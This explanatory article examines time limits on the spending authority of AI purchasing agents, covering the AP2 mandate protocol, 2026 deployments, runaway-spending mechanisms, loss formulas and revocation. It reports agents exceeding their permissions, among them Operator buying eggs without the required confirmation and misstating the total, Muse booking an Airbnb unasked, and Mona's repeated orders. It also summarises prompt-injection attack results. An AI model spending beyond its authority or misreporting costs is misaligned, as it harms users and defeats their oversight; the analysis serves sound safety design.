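# Time Limits on the Spending Authority of AI Purchasing Agents

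## How an AI agent gets permission to spend

An AI purchasing agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that selects goods and starts payments on a user's behalf. Some agents stop at the checkout and wait for the user to confirm. Others can finish the purchase while the user is asleep or at work, which requires permission the user gave earlier. The designer of such a permission can set a time limit, after which the agent needs new consent to pay.

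An agent's permission to spend can combine a time limit with other controls, such as a price cap, a restriction to certain shops, or a limit of one purchase. How much protection the time limit adds, and how much it inconveniences users whose errands it cuts short, depends on how the permission works.

### From instruction to payment

The standard example of a delegated purchase, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", comes from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2 is an open set of rules for payments by agents. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Other systems divide the work differently, but AP2 assigns each job to a named party, which makes the shoe purchase easy to follow.

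The user wants the shoes and the purchasing agent looks for them. The merchant sells them and fulfils the order. A credential provider, typically a digital wallet, stores the user's payment methods and releases one for a particular purchase. The merchant's payment processor handles the charge. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines it. One company can fill several of these roles.

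AP2 adds a "trusted surface", the screen where the user reads and approves the terms. It must run on conventional code that behaves the same way every time, not on a language model, because of the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

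Suppose the user makes the request at nine in the morning on 1 November. The agent repeats back what it has understood, and the user confirms that it should go ahead in their absence. The agent then drafts the conditions, the trusted surface displays them, and the user approves them with a fingerprint and closes the app. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the approval produces two linked, digitally signed records, one for the merchant about the goods and one for the payment companies about the money. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

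On 12 November the price falls to $94 with delivery included. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the exact goods and total. The agent writes a second pair of records, for this basket and this amount, and signs them with its own key. It sends the payment records to the credential provider, which checks the $94 charge against the user's conditions and creates a payment token, a stand-in for the card that works only for this transaction. The agent passes the token to the merchant with the records about the goods. The merchant compares those records with the basket and the user's conditions, then starts the payment. Its processor makes its own checks, the bank approves the payment, and signed receipts go back to the agent, all without anyone asking the user anything after 1 November.

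The price limit in AP2 applies to the amount charged, so if delivery had cost another $9, the total for the $94 shoes would have been $103 and the purchase would have failed the check. The merchant can also refuse to complete an order until the user confirms it, for instance if the request described a kind of shoe and no exact product.

### With the user present, and without

Payment specifications call the purchase just described "human not present". In an unattended purchase like this one, the user approves conditions and the agent later decides that a particular basket meets them. A purchase is attended if the user sees and approves the finished basket before payment, even if the agent has spent hours searching on its own.

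An attended purchase hardly needs lasting authority. The user taps to approve one basket at one price, and the payment goes through moments later. If the user doesn't tap, the agent can't spend anything. AP2 allows an attended approval to carry an expiry date too, but the approval only has to last for the short gap between the tap and the charge.

The unattended purchase is different because nobody knows when, or whether, the price will drop. The permission has to stay valid while the agent waits, and the agent can use it throughout that time, even if it is malfunctioning. Without an end date, the permission to buy the shoes would still be valid two years later, after the user had bought another pair and forgotten the request.

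### The terms of a permission

The vocabulary is small, and most of it fits the same pair of shoes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A signed digital record of what the user allows the agent to buy or pay | The record that the user approved by fingerprint on 1 November |
| Open mandate | A mandate that states conditions in advance and does not yet belong to one purchase | This model, size 9, for less than $100 |
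| Closed mandate | A mandate for one finished basket and one exact payment | One pair from this shop, $94, on this card |
| Time to live (TTL) | The length of time for which a permission stays valid after issue | 30 days |
| Expiry | The moment at which a permission stops being valid | 9:00 on 1 December |
| Per-purchase cap | The most that one purchase may cost | $100 for the pair |
| Total budget | The most that all purchases under one permission may cost together | $250 for the whole family's shoes |
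| Periodic allowance | A spending limit that renews each day, week or month | $60 a month for children's shoes |
| Single-use permission | A permission that ends as soon as one purchase has gone through | The agent buys one pair and cannot buy a second |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of a permission before it expires | The user finds a pair in town on 5 November and cancels the request |

A permission's time limit can be written as a duration (TTL) or as an end time (expiry). A permission issued at nine on 1 November with a TTL of 30 days expires at nine on 1 December. Software often stores the expiry as a timestamp in a field called `exp`. If the price has not dropped before the permission expires, the errand lapses unless the user renews consent, which is called re-approval.

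Revocation and expiry both end a permission, but revocation works only if the user remembers that the permission exists and cancels it. Expiry needs no action from the user, which is much of its appeal for errands people set up once and then forget.

### Three clocks

A delegated purchase can involve three separate time limits, and descriptions of payment products do not always make clear which one they mean.

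The first time limit sets how long the permission lasts, which in the example is from 1 November to 1 December. During that month the agent may look for the shoes and commit the user to buying them.

The payment token has its own time limit, which starts only when the credential provider creates the token on 12 November. A limit of, for example, fifteen minutes restricts what a thief can do with the token, but it does not shorten the agent's permission to spend. If the shop rejects the order, AP2 allows the agent to try again under the same open mandate once it has the rejection, and the credential provider can then issue another token. Customers therefore cannot tell from a wallet company's advertised token lifetime how long an agent may keep shopping.

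A token can also outlast the permission to spend. If the agent obtains a token at 8:58 on 1 December, two minutes before the permission ends, the token remains usable until 9:13. Whether a charge at 9:05 succeeds depends on which of the two expiry times the merchant and its processor check.

The third limit is the date on which the payment may be executed. Our user might want the shoes as soon as the price drops but no charge before payday on 25 November. AP2 lets a payment mandate carry an execution date, and lets the user restrict that date to a window. If the mandate has no date, payment is immediate. An instruction to pay "no later than 30 November" limits when money may move, although it resembles an expiry date, which limits how long the agent has authority to act. An agent could commit to a purchase on 29 November, while its permission is in force, and schedule the payment for 5 December,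 after the permission has ended. To stop such a payment, a system has to compare the payment date with the date the permission ends.

### Deployment by late 2026

Most consumer agents that could pay for things in late 2026 still asked the user first. But requests like the shoe purchase were already an ordinary feature at Amazon, which offers eligible Prime members an option called Auto Buy. Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature* gives a typical instruction: "Buy these headphones when they are $75 or less." When the price reaches the target, Amazon places the order with the customer's default payment method. Amazon runs both the shop and the agent and already has the customer's card on file, so it doesn't need to prove the customer's consent to a separate merchant. AP2's signed mandates are for the harder case in which the shop and the agent are run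 by different companies with no existing relationship.

Progress on that harder case has been slow, as OpenAI's attempts show. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside a chat (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025), and it retired the feature in March 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*, the process was prone to errors, and merchants disliked the 4% fee. OpenAI, quoted in Payments Dive, said the first version lacked flexibility.

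On 10 June 2026 Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, so that an agent could potentially pay any merchant that takes Visa. The company promised spending limits, mandatory approval steps and lists of approved merchants. In its example, a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT finds a pair and buys it. But Visa expected most transactions at first to involve a notification and a human approval, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) added that Visa and OpenAI did not yet know exactly what users would see.

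On 13 November, OpenAI launched a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It is available at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and only through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. Every purchase is attended, because the user must pass a security check by reviewing the merchant, items, total and card, then confirming with a face or fingerprint scan. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases later, under rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods. The first release doesn't offer this, so a shopper waiting for cheaper shoes would still have to confirm the purchase when the price fell.

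Rival agents work in much the same way. Meta's Muse agent, released in September, presents each purchase to the user for final approval. Claude Duet, which Anthropic released as a preview on 21 October, also buys with approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

Card companies and retailers have gone further than the AI companies. On 17 September Mastercard introduced a virtual card that a user can give to an agent, which may then buy online without asking before each purchase. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cardholder can limit the amount, restrict the retailers or require approval. Walmart said on 21 October that it would launch "Agent Profiles" within a month. Customers will be able to let an agent buy on its own up to a limit they set, such as $50, $100 or $200, and to delete its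 profile at any time. Approval of every purchase remains the default, and Walmart reserves the right to ask again even within the limit, according to the Polish news report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Amazon blocks outside agents from its shop.

The sums are still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales in 2026. That figure probably includes many purchases that a user approved at the last step, so the total for unattended purchases must be smaller. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* describes research in which 12% of merchants called themselves truly ready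 for this kind of commerce, and 6% of consumers would let an agent buy on its own.

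## What runaway spending is and how it starts

Runaway spending occurs when an agent keeps spending money in a way its user did not intend and nothing in the agent's own process stops it. A single purchase does not qualify, even a very bad one. The user's intention counts at each purchase as well as at the original instruction, so a recurring order that the user welcomed in March can be unintended by September.

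The agent's own process means the software that runs the agent and the instructions it works under. It may include a limit on retries, a record of past orders or a rule to ask before paying. Card limits, expiry dates and users who notice strange charges are outside it. If an agent keeps ordering the same shoes until the card reaches its limit, that is runaway spending, even though the limit kept the loss small.

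Whether a case counts as runaway spending can therefore depend on why the spending stopped. Suppose an agent orders the shoes twice by mistake, and the bank statement shows two charges of $94. If the agent stopped because it read the first receipt, the user just has a duplicate order to return. The case is runaway spending if the agent stopped only because the shop sold out of size 9.

### Bad purchases, large purchases and fraud

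In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes his February 2025 test of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf. Fowler asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts, which had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved its search to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from his phone that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

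Fowler had asked Operator only to search, and OpenAI's rules required it to get confirmation before any purchase. OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Still, this was a single bad purchase rather than runaway spending, because Operator bought the eggs once, reported the purchase, and had nothing left to buy. It also declined an Instacart membership at checkout. If it had accepted one that renewed automatically, the same errand could have left Fowler paying for months.

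The amount of money does not determine whether spending is runaway either. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. That is almost a thousand times the price of the eggs, but it is still a single commitment. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet made the agent, said such problems can happen when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

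A large purchase is not a failure if the user wanted it. An agent told to buy a particular $2,000 sofa has done its job when it buys the sofa, even if the user is away at the time. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* describes a test of an Amazon tool that buys at a target price, and such a purchase is what the user asked for. Repeated purchases can be intended too, as when an agent orders groceries every week within an allowance.

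Fraud by an outsider differs from runaway spending because the thief, not the agent, spends the money, even if the user's agent made the theft possible. Bretton Auerbach, another startup founder, warned CBS News that an agent could paste a card number into a phishing site, in which case the thief would make the charges. The two categories overlap when an attacker causes runaway spending by deliberately feeding an agent material that keeps it repeating paid steps.

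### How a runaway starts

Runaway spending can start when an agent retries an order without knowing whether the first one went through. In the shoe example, the agent sends its order on 12 November and the shop charges the card, but the reply never arrives. AP2 allows a second attempt under the same permission once the agent has received a rejection. A less careful system may allow one after a timeout, when the agent cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. The agent then waits half a minute and orders again. The shop treats this as a second sale unless it recognises the repeat.

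If the cause was a brief network failure, the user gets two pairs of shoes. But if the shop has redesigned its confirmation page and the agent can no longer read it, the agent will mistake every successful order for a failure. Ten attempts cost $940, even though each order is within the $100 price limit. This kind of mistake is plausible. Operator misreported the total for the eggs as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

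A loop with no stopping condition is a more general fault. Agents built on language models work in loops. The model chooses a step, other software carries it out, the result goes back to the model, and the model chooses again. Normally the loop ends when the model's output signals that the job is done. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of exit, which depends on the model's output, from a fixed limit such as a maximum number of rounds. A loop that has only the first kind may never end.

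Their main example comes from a software project called bisheng. Its code calls a model and repeats the call as long as the answer includes a request for another web search. Each round adds the latest answer to the model's input for the next, so the rounds get more expensive. The code sets no limit on rounds or time. In a virtual assistant from NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again, also without a limit.

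A single faulty input can cause runaway spending. For example, a user tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee, and the agent orders a bag whenever the recorded stock is below two. If the record is stuck at zero, the agent orders another bag at every check, without crashing or breaking its rule.

Developers can limit the number of steps an agent takes, and the common agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) have settings for this, but these settings don't limit spending. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop with a two-cent budget in three frameworks that limited steps or turns. All three overspent in each of 30 runs because the settings count calls regardless of their price. Two tools that did track money also overspent because they checked the total only after each call had returned. Khan's own tool, which reserves the estimated cost before a call,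 stayed within the budget. Limiting a purchasing agent to five orders would likewise cap a shopper's loss only if the price of each order were also capped.

A standing task can also continue after it is no longer needed. A couple asks an agent to buy infant formula every month, at $48 a time. The baby moves on to solid food and the parents forget about the instruction, but the agent keeps ordering. Over a year they spend $576 on formula that nobody wants. The agent is correctly following a valid instruction, and it gets no signal that the reason for it has gone. This example is based on how standing orders work, not on a recorded incident. A broken retry can repeat within seconds, but the formula takes months to become expensive.

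In the last mechanism, several agents spend against the same limit. Khan reproduced it with three agents and a shared cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the remaining budget, called a language model at a cost of 23 units, and recorded the cost when the reply arrived. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three passed, and together they spent 69 units. When Khan made the agents take turns reserving their estimated costs before calling the model, the first reservation left too little for the others, and the total was 23 units.

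The unprotected version overspent in all 30 trials, but this is little evidence of how often real systems overspend. Khan built the test to show the fault and used a setting that makes the model's output nearly identical each time, so the 30 trials are close to a single observation. He also found that the overspending occurred only when three calls cost more than the cap.

A family has a total shoe budget of $250 and three purchasing agents, one for each child. Each agent finds a pair at $94, sees the whole $250 unspent, and pays, so the family spends $282. The $32 excess is not runaway spending on its own, since each agent stops after one pair. The danger is greater if agents can start other agents that make the same flawed check, because the overspending then grows with each new agent. The family also cannot rely on a budget that fails this way to contain a retry loop.

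### Budget overruns in public fault reports

Much of the evidence that agents overspend comes from software developers. Khan's catalogue, published in June 2026, lists 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 projects in 18 software ecosystems. The reports date from 2023 to April 2026.

Khan looked at agent projects with at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. He kept those that offered a budget setting or had a fault report with runaway costs in its title, then searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He retained 110 of 167 candidates. He classed 63 as overruns reported by users, 28 as cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 as requests for such a control, and 5 as borderline.

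One user's report of about $2,150 in unintended spending accounts for most of the catalogue's recorded losses. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of a loop in the step that condenses long conversations. Developers fixed that fault within two days of the report, and fixed several others the same day they were reported. Khan found no case where anyone stopped an overrun before a user paid for it, though a collection of fault reports would be unlikely to include one.

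As Khan repeatedly notes, the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. He chose projects partly because they had reported overruns, then searched them using terms meant to find overruns. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, so the 63 cannot be converted into a rate. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, and complaints that users made in private. It has 52 entries from 2025 and 25 from 2024, but Khan does not treat this as a rise in the failure rate because the number of agent projects also grew.

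Khan tried to reduce the problem with a second sample of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without the budget keywords. Twelve of them had reports that appeared to qualify, which suggests that the first sample was not unusual. But only one person classified the second set, relying on the title and first comment for more than half of the reports. Khan makes no claim about frequency from this sample either.

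The causes of these faults are less certain than their existence. An independent second rater of the main catalogue agreed closely with the original labels on the type of report, but much less on the mechanism behind each one. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 for type and 0.44 for mechanism. Khan attributes 27 of the 110 entries to retry loops and 11 to agents that share or delegate a budget, but because of this disagreement those figures are a rough guide.

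### Possible loops in agent code

In July 2026, Hou and colleagues looked for dangerous loops before they had cost anyone money. They collected 6,549 agent applications from GitHub, all written in Python with one of eight common frameworks, and excluded tutorials and isolated examples. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyzes a program's code without running it.

IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops and limits. It then maps which steps can trigger which others, and finds the cycles that can return to a paid step or keep enlarging the agent's stored text. Finally, it checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle, because a cap on an inner loop won't stop the cycle if an outer loop keeps restarting the inner one.

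This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, which the language model GPT-5.5 narrowed to 74 potential findings. Two of the researchers independently examined all 74, agreed on 94.6% and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, where a limit existed in a form the tool didn't recognise. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 findings), unlimited tool calls (16) and agents that could exchange messages indefinitely (14).

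"Confirmed" means that the reviewers judged the code capable of looping without an effective limit. They did not observe 68 agents doing so, and some of these loops may never start in practice. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this percentage does not measure how often agents fail. IAL-Scan also missed seven loops that the researchers found when they checked alerts from two other methods. When they repeated the whole analysis twice, the language model's filter let through only 64 of the 68 loops the first time and 60 the second.

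The evidence from both studies mostly concerns computing bills rather than purchases. Khan's overruns are largely charges for using language models. Hou and colleagues list the likely effects of their 68 loops as model costs, overloaded model services, overfull context and exhausted request limits on outside tools. An agent waiting for the price of shoes to drop could run into any of these problems overnight, and its operator could owe the model provider a large sum even if the agent bought nothing.

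A loop can repeat a purchase just as it can repeat a web search, because an agent framework handles both as tool calls. But the frequencies and losses seen with runaway model calls don't carry over to shopping. Model calls cost little and can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks at the bill. Each repeated order costs far more, but a shopping loop has more chances to fail early, because an order has to get past a shop and a bank and may set off an alert like the one on Fowler's phone.

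### Recorded shopping incidents

The closest recorded case to runaway spending comes from a café that the research company Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. An AI agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini model, was in charge of everything except making and serving the coffee. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 gloves and, although the kitchen had no stove, 120 eggs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's own account, which says Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

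Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave a likely cause in AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window. Once the record of an old order drops out of that window, a rule such as "don't order what is already on its way" stops working, because the agent has no trace of having placed the order.

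The ten orders meet the definition's first condition because the spending was repeated. The other two conditions are harder to judge. PYMNTS counts only the delivery fees as waste, so Andon Labs may have wanted the goods and objected only to paying for ten deliveries. It is also unclear whether Mona stopped on its own or a staff member stopped it. The café had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000 when AP reported on it, but much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

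Among individual users, the recorded cases from 2025 and 2026 are single bad purchases like the eggs. Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026), a Hungarian summary of other outlets' reporting, says that Meta's Muse agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb for a Meta employee without permission. Muse is supposed to ask for approval before every purchase, as Operator was, so in both cases the safeguard that failed was part of the agent itself. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave agents $100 each to trade on behalf of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals, and one participant ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

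Agents often choose the wrong product. Infostart also reports a Visa test in which 22 models failed nearly 43% of shopping trials. In 54% of the failures, the model recommended a product that did not meet the shopper's needs, and even the best models failed almost a fifth of the time. These figures do not show how often an agent would buy the wrong product again.

A brief search of news and web reports turned up no consumer whose agent had kept buying unwanted goods. A longer search might find one, and a user who got a quick refund would have little reason to report the problem publicly. Agents also had few opportunities to do so, because most consumer agents in late 2026 still asked for approval before each payment.

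## What a time limit caps and what it leaves open

The argument for expiry dates rests mostly on reasoning because there are few recorded cases of runaway shopping. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them. Users don't watch their agents all the time, and they can withdraw a permission only after noticing that something is wrong. A permission should therefore end without anyone having to act.

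### Testing the argument

Agents can go wrong even when nobody is attacking them, as they did when they bought the eggs and the 6,000 napkins. Prompt injection adds to the risk. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models sometimes obeyed hidden instructions, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

A longer permission gives attackers more chances, because an agent that waits a month for cheaper shoes reads more pages than one that waits a day. If an agent meets ten hostile pages, and each attack has an independent chance of success at these rates, the chance that at least one works is about 5% at the lowest rate and 59% at the highest. Real attacks are not independent, because a trick that fails once will probably fail again. Most shop pages also contain no attack.

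An expiry date does not stop an agent from misreading a page and placing a bad order within its first two minutes. A user worried about wrong purchases would do better to restrict what the agent may buy and at what price. Muruaga similarly argues that the harm from prompt injection depends on what a misled agent has authority to do. To test this, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into each run, as if the model had already been deceived. In simulated banking tasks, 75% of attempts to send money to the attacker succeeded without protection, and none succeeded when software outside the model enforced a rule against combining certain kinds of action.

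In another set of tests, though, about 60% of the attacks that aimed at direct harm still got through, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. An unwanted order that meets all the user's conditions is one such action. A time limit won't stop the first order, but it can stop the agent from repeating it next week.

By definition, users don't watch unattended purchases. It is less clear how closely they watch when they could, and the best evidence comes from programming. In Anthropic's study of its agent Claude Code, new users let it work without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users grant more autonomy as they gain experience, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that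 the most trusting let it run for more than forty minutes at a stretch.

Users who approve fewer steps may still be paying attention. Digital Watch adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. Perhaps they have replaced constant checking with stepping in when needed. A shopper with bank alerts can do the same, as Fowler did after a phone alert about the eggs. But a programmer is probably at the computer while the agent works, and a shopper may be asleep. Alerts shorten the time when nobody is watching, and the value of an expiry date depends on how much of that time is left.

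Evidence from subscriptions suggests that people fail to withdraw permissions they no longer want. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses records from a large card network to study what happens when a customer's payment card is replaced. The old card stops working, so the subscription ends unless the customer supplies new details. In an earlier version of the study, covering ten popular services, about 2% of subscribers cancelled in a typical month, but at least 8% did so in a month when their card changed (Harford, 2023, *Netflix and bill*). *Selling Subscriptions* estimates that obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* reports that the increase ranges from 14% to more than 200%.

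A replaced card acts as an unplanned expiry date, and the jump in cancellations suggests that many people had been paying for things they didn't want. Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion*, a set of slides responding to the study, that people may fail to cancel because they have forgotten or because acting takes effort. A forced decision helps people who forgot, but the jump may also include people who wanted to keep a subscription and put off typing in a new card number. A user who ignores a shopping agent's renewal request may likewise still want the item.

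A more direct objection is that software can notice unwanted purchases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists events that should trigger revocation, including a finished task, a leaked credential and an abnormal pattern of requests. A program could easily spot ten identical orders in five minutes. It would have more difficulty with the monthly infant formula, because each unwanted order looks exactly like the ones the parents wanted. In *SoK*, a review of payments between agents on blockchains, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly describe how a standing rule can be safe when the user sets it and become unsafe later, while every payment still satisfies it. Automatic detection therefore works best against fast, unusual spending, which leaves an expiry date most useful against slow spending that looks normal.

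Single-use permissions and total budgets also run out by themselves, so even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that the permission should have a time limit. For a user who knows how many things to buy, either seems to suit the errand better than a time limit.

Both limits end a permission only through spending, so neither would end a forgotten request to buy shoes at a lower price if the price never dropped. Only a date ends an unused permission without any action from the user.

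### The largest possible loss

The contribution of each limit is easier to see in a formula for the most that an agent can spend after something goes wrong:

**L = min(B, N × c, r × T × c)**

The most the agent can spend is the smallest of three amounts: the total budget (B), the cost of all the remaining purchases at the per-purchase cap (Nc), and the cost of as many purchases as fit into the remaining time at that cap (rTc). Here N is the number of purchases the permission still allows, c is the per-purchase cap, r is the fastest rate at which the agent can complete purchases, and T is the time left before the permission expires. A limit that the user didn't set counts as infinite.

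In the formula, r × T needs rounding up to a whole number of purchases, because an agent can't place part of an order. L is the amount spent, so any refunds would reduce the final loss.

Suppose an agent gets stuck in a retry loop and repeats a $20 order every 30 seconds. With an hour left on its permission, it can place 120 orders and spend $2,400. With five minutes left, it can place 10 orders and spend $200. Shortening the permission reduces the largest possible loss from the loop in the same proportion.

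If the agent also has a total budget of $100, it has to stop after its fifth order, two minutes after the first, whether the permission lasts five minutes or an hour. The expiry date would reduce the loss further only if it came within those two minutes. The shoe errand allows one purchase of up to $100, so the largest loss is $100 whether the permission lasts a day or a year.

If the user sets no budget, count limit or price cap, expiry doesn't cap the loss. In five minutes, an agent can commit its user to the $30,000 speaking slot in Davos, or to something much more expensive. In practice, the bank would eventually block purchases that exceed the card's credit limit, but that protection is separate from the time limit.

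An unlimited order rate has the same effect, even with a price cap. The figure of $200 for five minutes assumes one agent ordering at a fixed speed. If that agent starts nine more that share its permission, and all ten order at that speed, the figure becomes $2,000. Users rarely set the order rate, r. It usually depends on how quickly shops process orders and how many agents are running, so any loss estimate based on expiry also requires a guess about speed.

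The other terms of the formula hold only if some program enforces them, and a field's name may not match the limit it sets. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol for passing permissions from one agent to another, using tokens with a "budget" field. A budget of 50 lets the receiving agent spend up to 50 cents. But the program that checks the token doesn't add up past spending, and the protocol leaves that to the software running the agents. If that software keeps no total, ten charges of 50 cents could all pass. In the loss formula, this "budget" is therefore c, the per-purchase cap, and B remains infinite.

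Some systems declare limits that they don't enforce. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that tells operators, before a run begins, the most attempts an agent can make. The system is for computing work, not shopping. When the researchers checked their own work, they found six limits that the system declared but did not enforce anywhere.

Even a total budget can fail when messages are lost. Suppose a program sets aside $20 from a $100 budget before each order and puts the money back if no confirmation arrives in time. If the shop accepts the orders but every confirmation is lost, the available balance returns to $100 before each attempt, and the program never stops ordering. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, treat returning money to the budget after a timeout as a fault. Their design ties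 each reservation to one operation, with a maximum charge, a named recipient and a label that identifies repeats. Their tests, run on software models and a small database system, caught a deliberately faulty version that returned the money after timeouts.

An expiry time is worth keeping even when the budget looks sufficient. If the lost confirmations disable the budget, a five-minute expiry still stops the $20 orders at $200, because the clock runs whether or not the program counts the orders correctly.

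### When expiry comes before discovery

So far we have assumed that the loop runs until a limit stops it, but the user may notice and cancel first. Let D be the time from the start of the fault until a cancellation takes effect. The agent can then spend only for the shorter of T and D, so an expiry date saves money only if T is shorter than D. In the example, with no total budget, the amounts are as follows.

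| Time left on the permission | Cancellation takes effect after 10 minutes | Cancellation takes effect after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $200 | $200 |
| 1 hour | $400 | $2,400 |
| 24 hours | $400 | $19,200 |

A user who reacts to an alert within ten minutes gains nothing from shortening a 24-hour permission to an hour. If the same user sleeps through the alert, the change saves $16,800. The evidence on how closely people watch is therefore important, because the same permission can be safe at lunchtime but dangerous overnight.

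D includes both noticing the problem and getting the cancellation to whoever checks the permission. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a valid signature and an unexpired date don't show that nobody has revoked the permission since it was issued. The checker needs a live answer or a sufficiently recent signed status report. If a shop accepts reports up to ten minutes old, the agent may be able to keep buying for ten minutes after the user cancels, which is enough time for another $400 of orders.

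*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible in systems that check tokens offline. One solution it discusses is to give every token a short life, such as five minutes, and make the agent keep fetching new ones. After a revocation the next request fails, so the agent loses its authority within about five minutes. This approach adds some delay.

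This use of expiry is easy to confuse with the one in the $20 example. Short-lived tokens make a revocation take effect quickly, but somebody still has to revoke the agent's permission. If nobody has noticed the loop, every request for a new token succeeds, and the agent can keep ordering all night with a series of five-minute tokens. The $200 maximum holds only if the agent can't renew its permission without the user.

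Revoking an agent's authority or letting it expire does not necessarily cancel an order that a shop has already accepted, so L can miss charges that arrive late. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, distinguish ending an agent's authority from accounting for work already under way.

### Allowances that renew

When the spending limit is a periodic allowance, an expiry date has a different role, which is to cap the total. An allowance of $60 a day would stop the $20 loop after three orders, and on that day it would work better than a five-minute expiry. But the agent could place three more orders the next morning. Without an end date, the allowance permits $21,900 of spending a year, with no lifetime maximum. The loop would spend more slowly, which may make it harder to spot on a bank statement.

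*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the total spending authority granted by permissions signed by crypto wallets. An allowance of p per period authorizes n × p in total, where n is the number of periods the permission overlaps. A user who allows $25 a day for seven days therefore authorizes $175, although the approval screen may show only "$25 per day". Without an end date, n has no maximum, so neither does the total.

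Under this rule, a one-month permission can touch two monthly periods. Suppose the permission from section one runs from 9 a.m. on 1 November to 9 a.m. on 1 December, with an allowance of $60 a month for children's shoes. If the allowance renews at midnight on the first of each month, the agent can spend $60 in November and another $60 in the first nine hours of December. A user who thought a one-month permission meant $60 has authorised $120. Counting the monthly periods from the moment of approval would avoid this.

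You et al. tested how well different safety checks handle such permissions. They generated 30 periodic allowances that could exceed the buyer's total limit. A check that simulated only the intended payment accepted all 30, because that payment stayed within the limit. When they altered their own checking program to treat one period's allowance as the total, it accepted 25 permissions it should have rejected.

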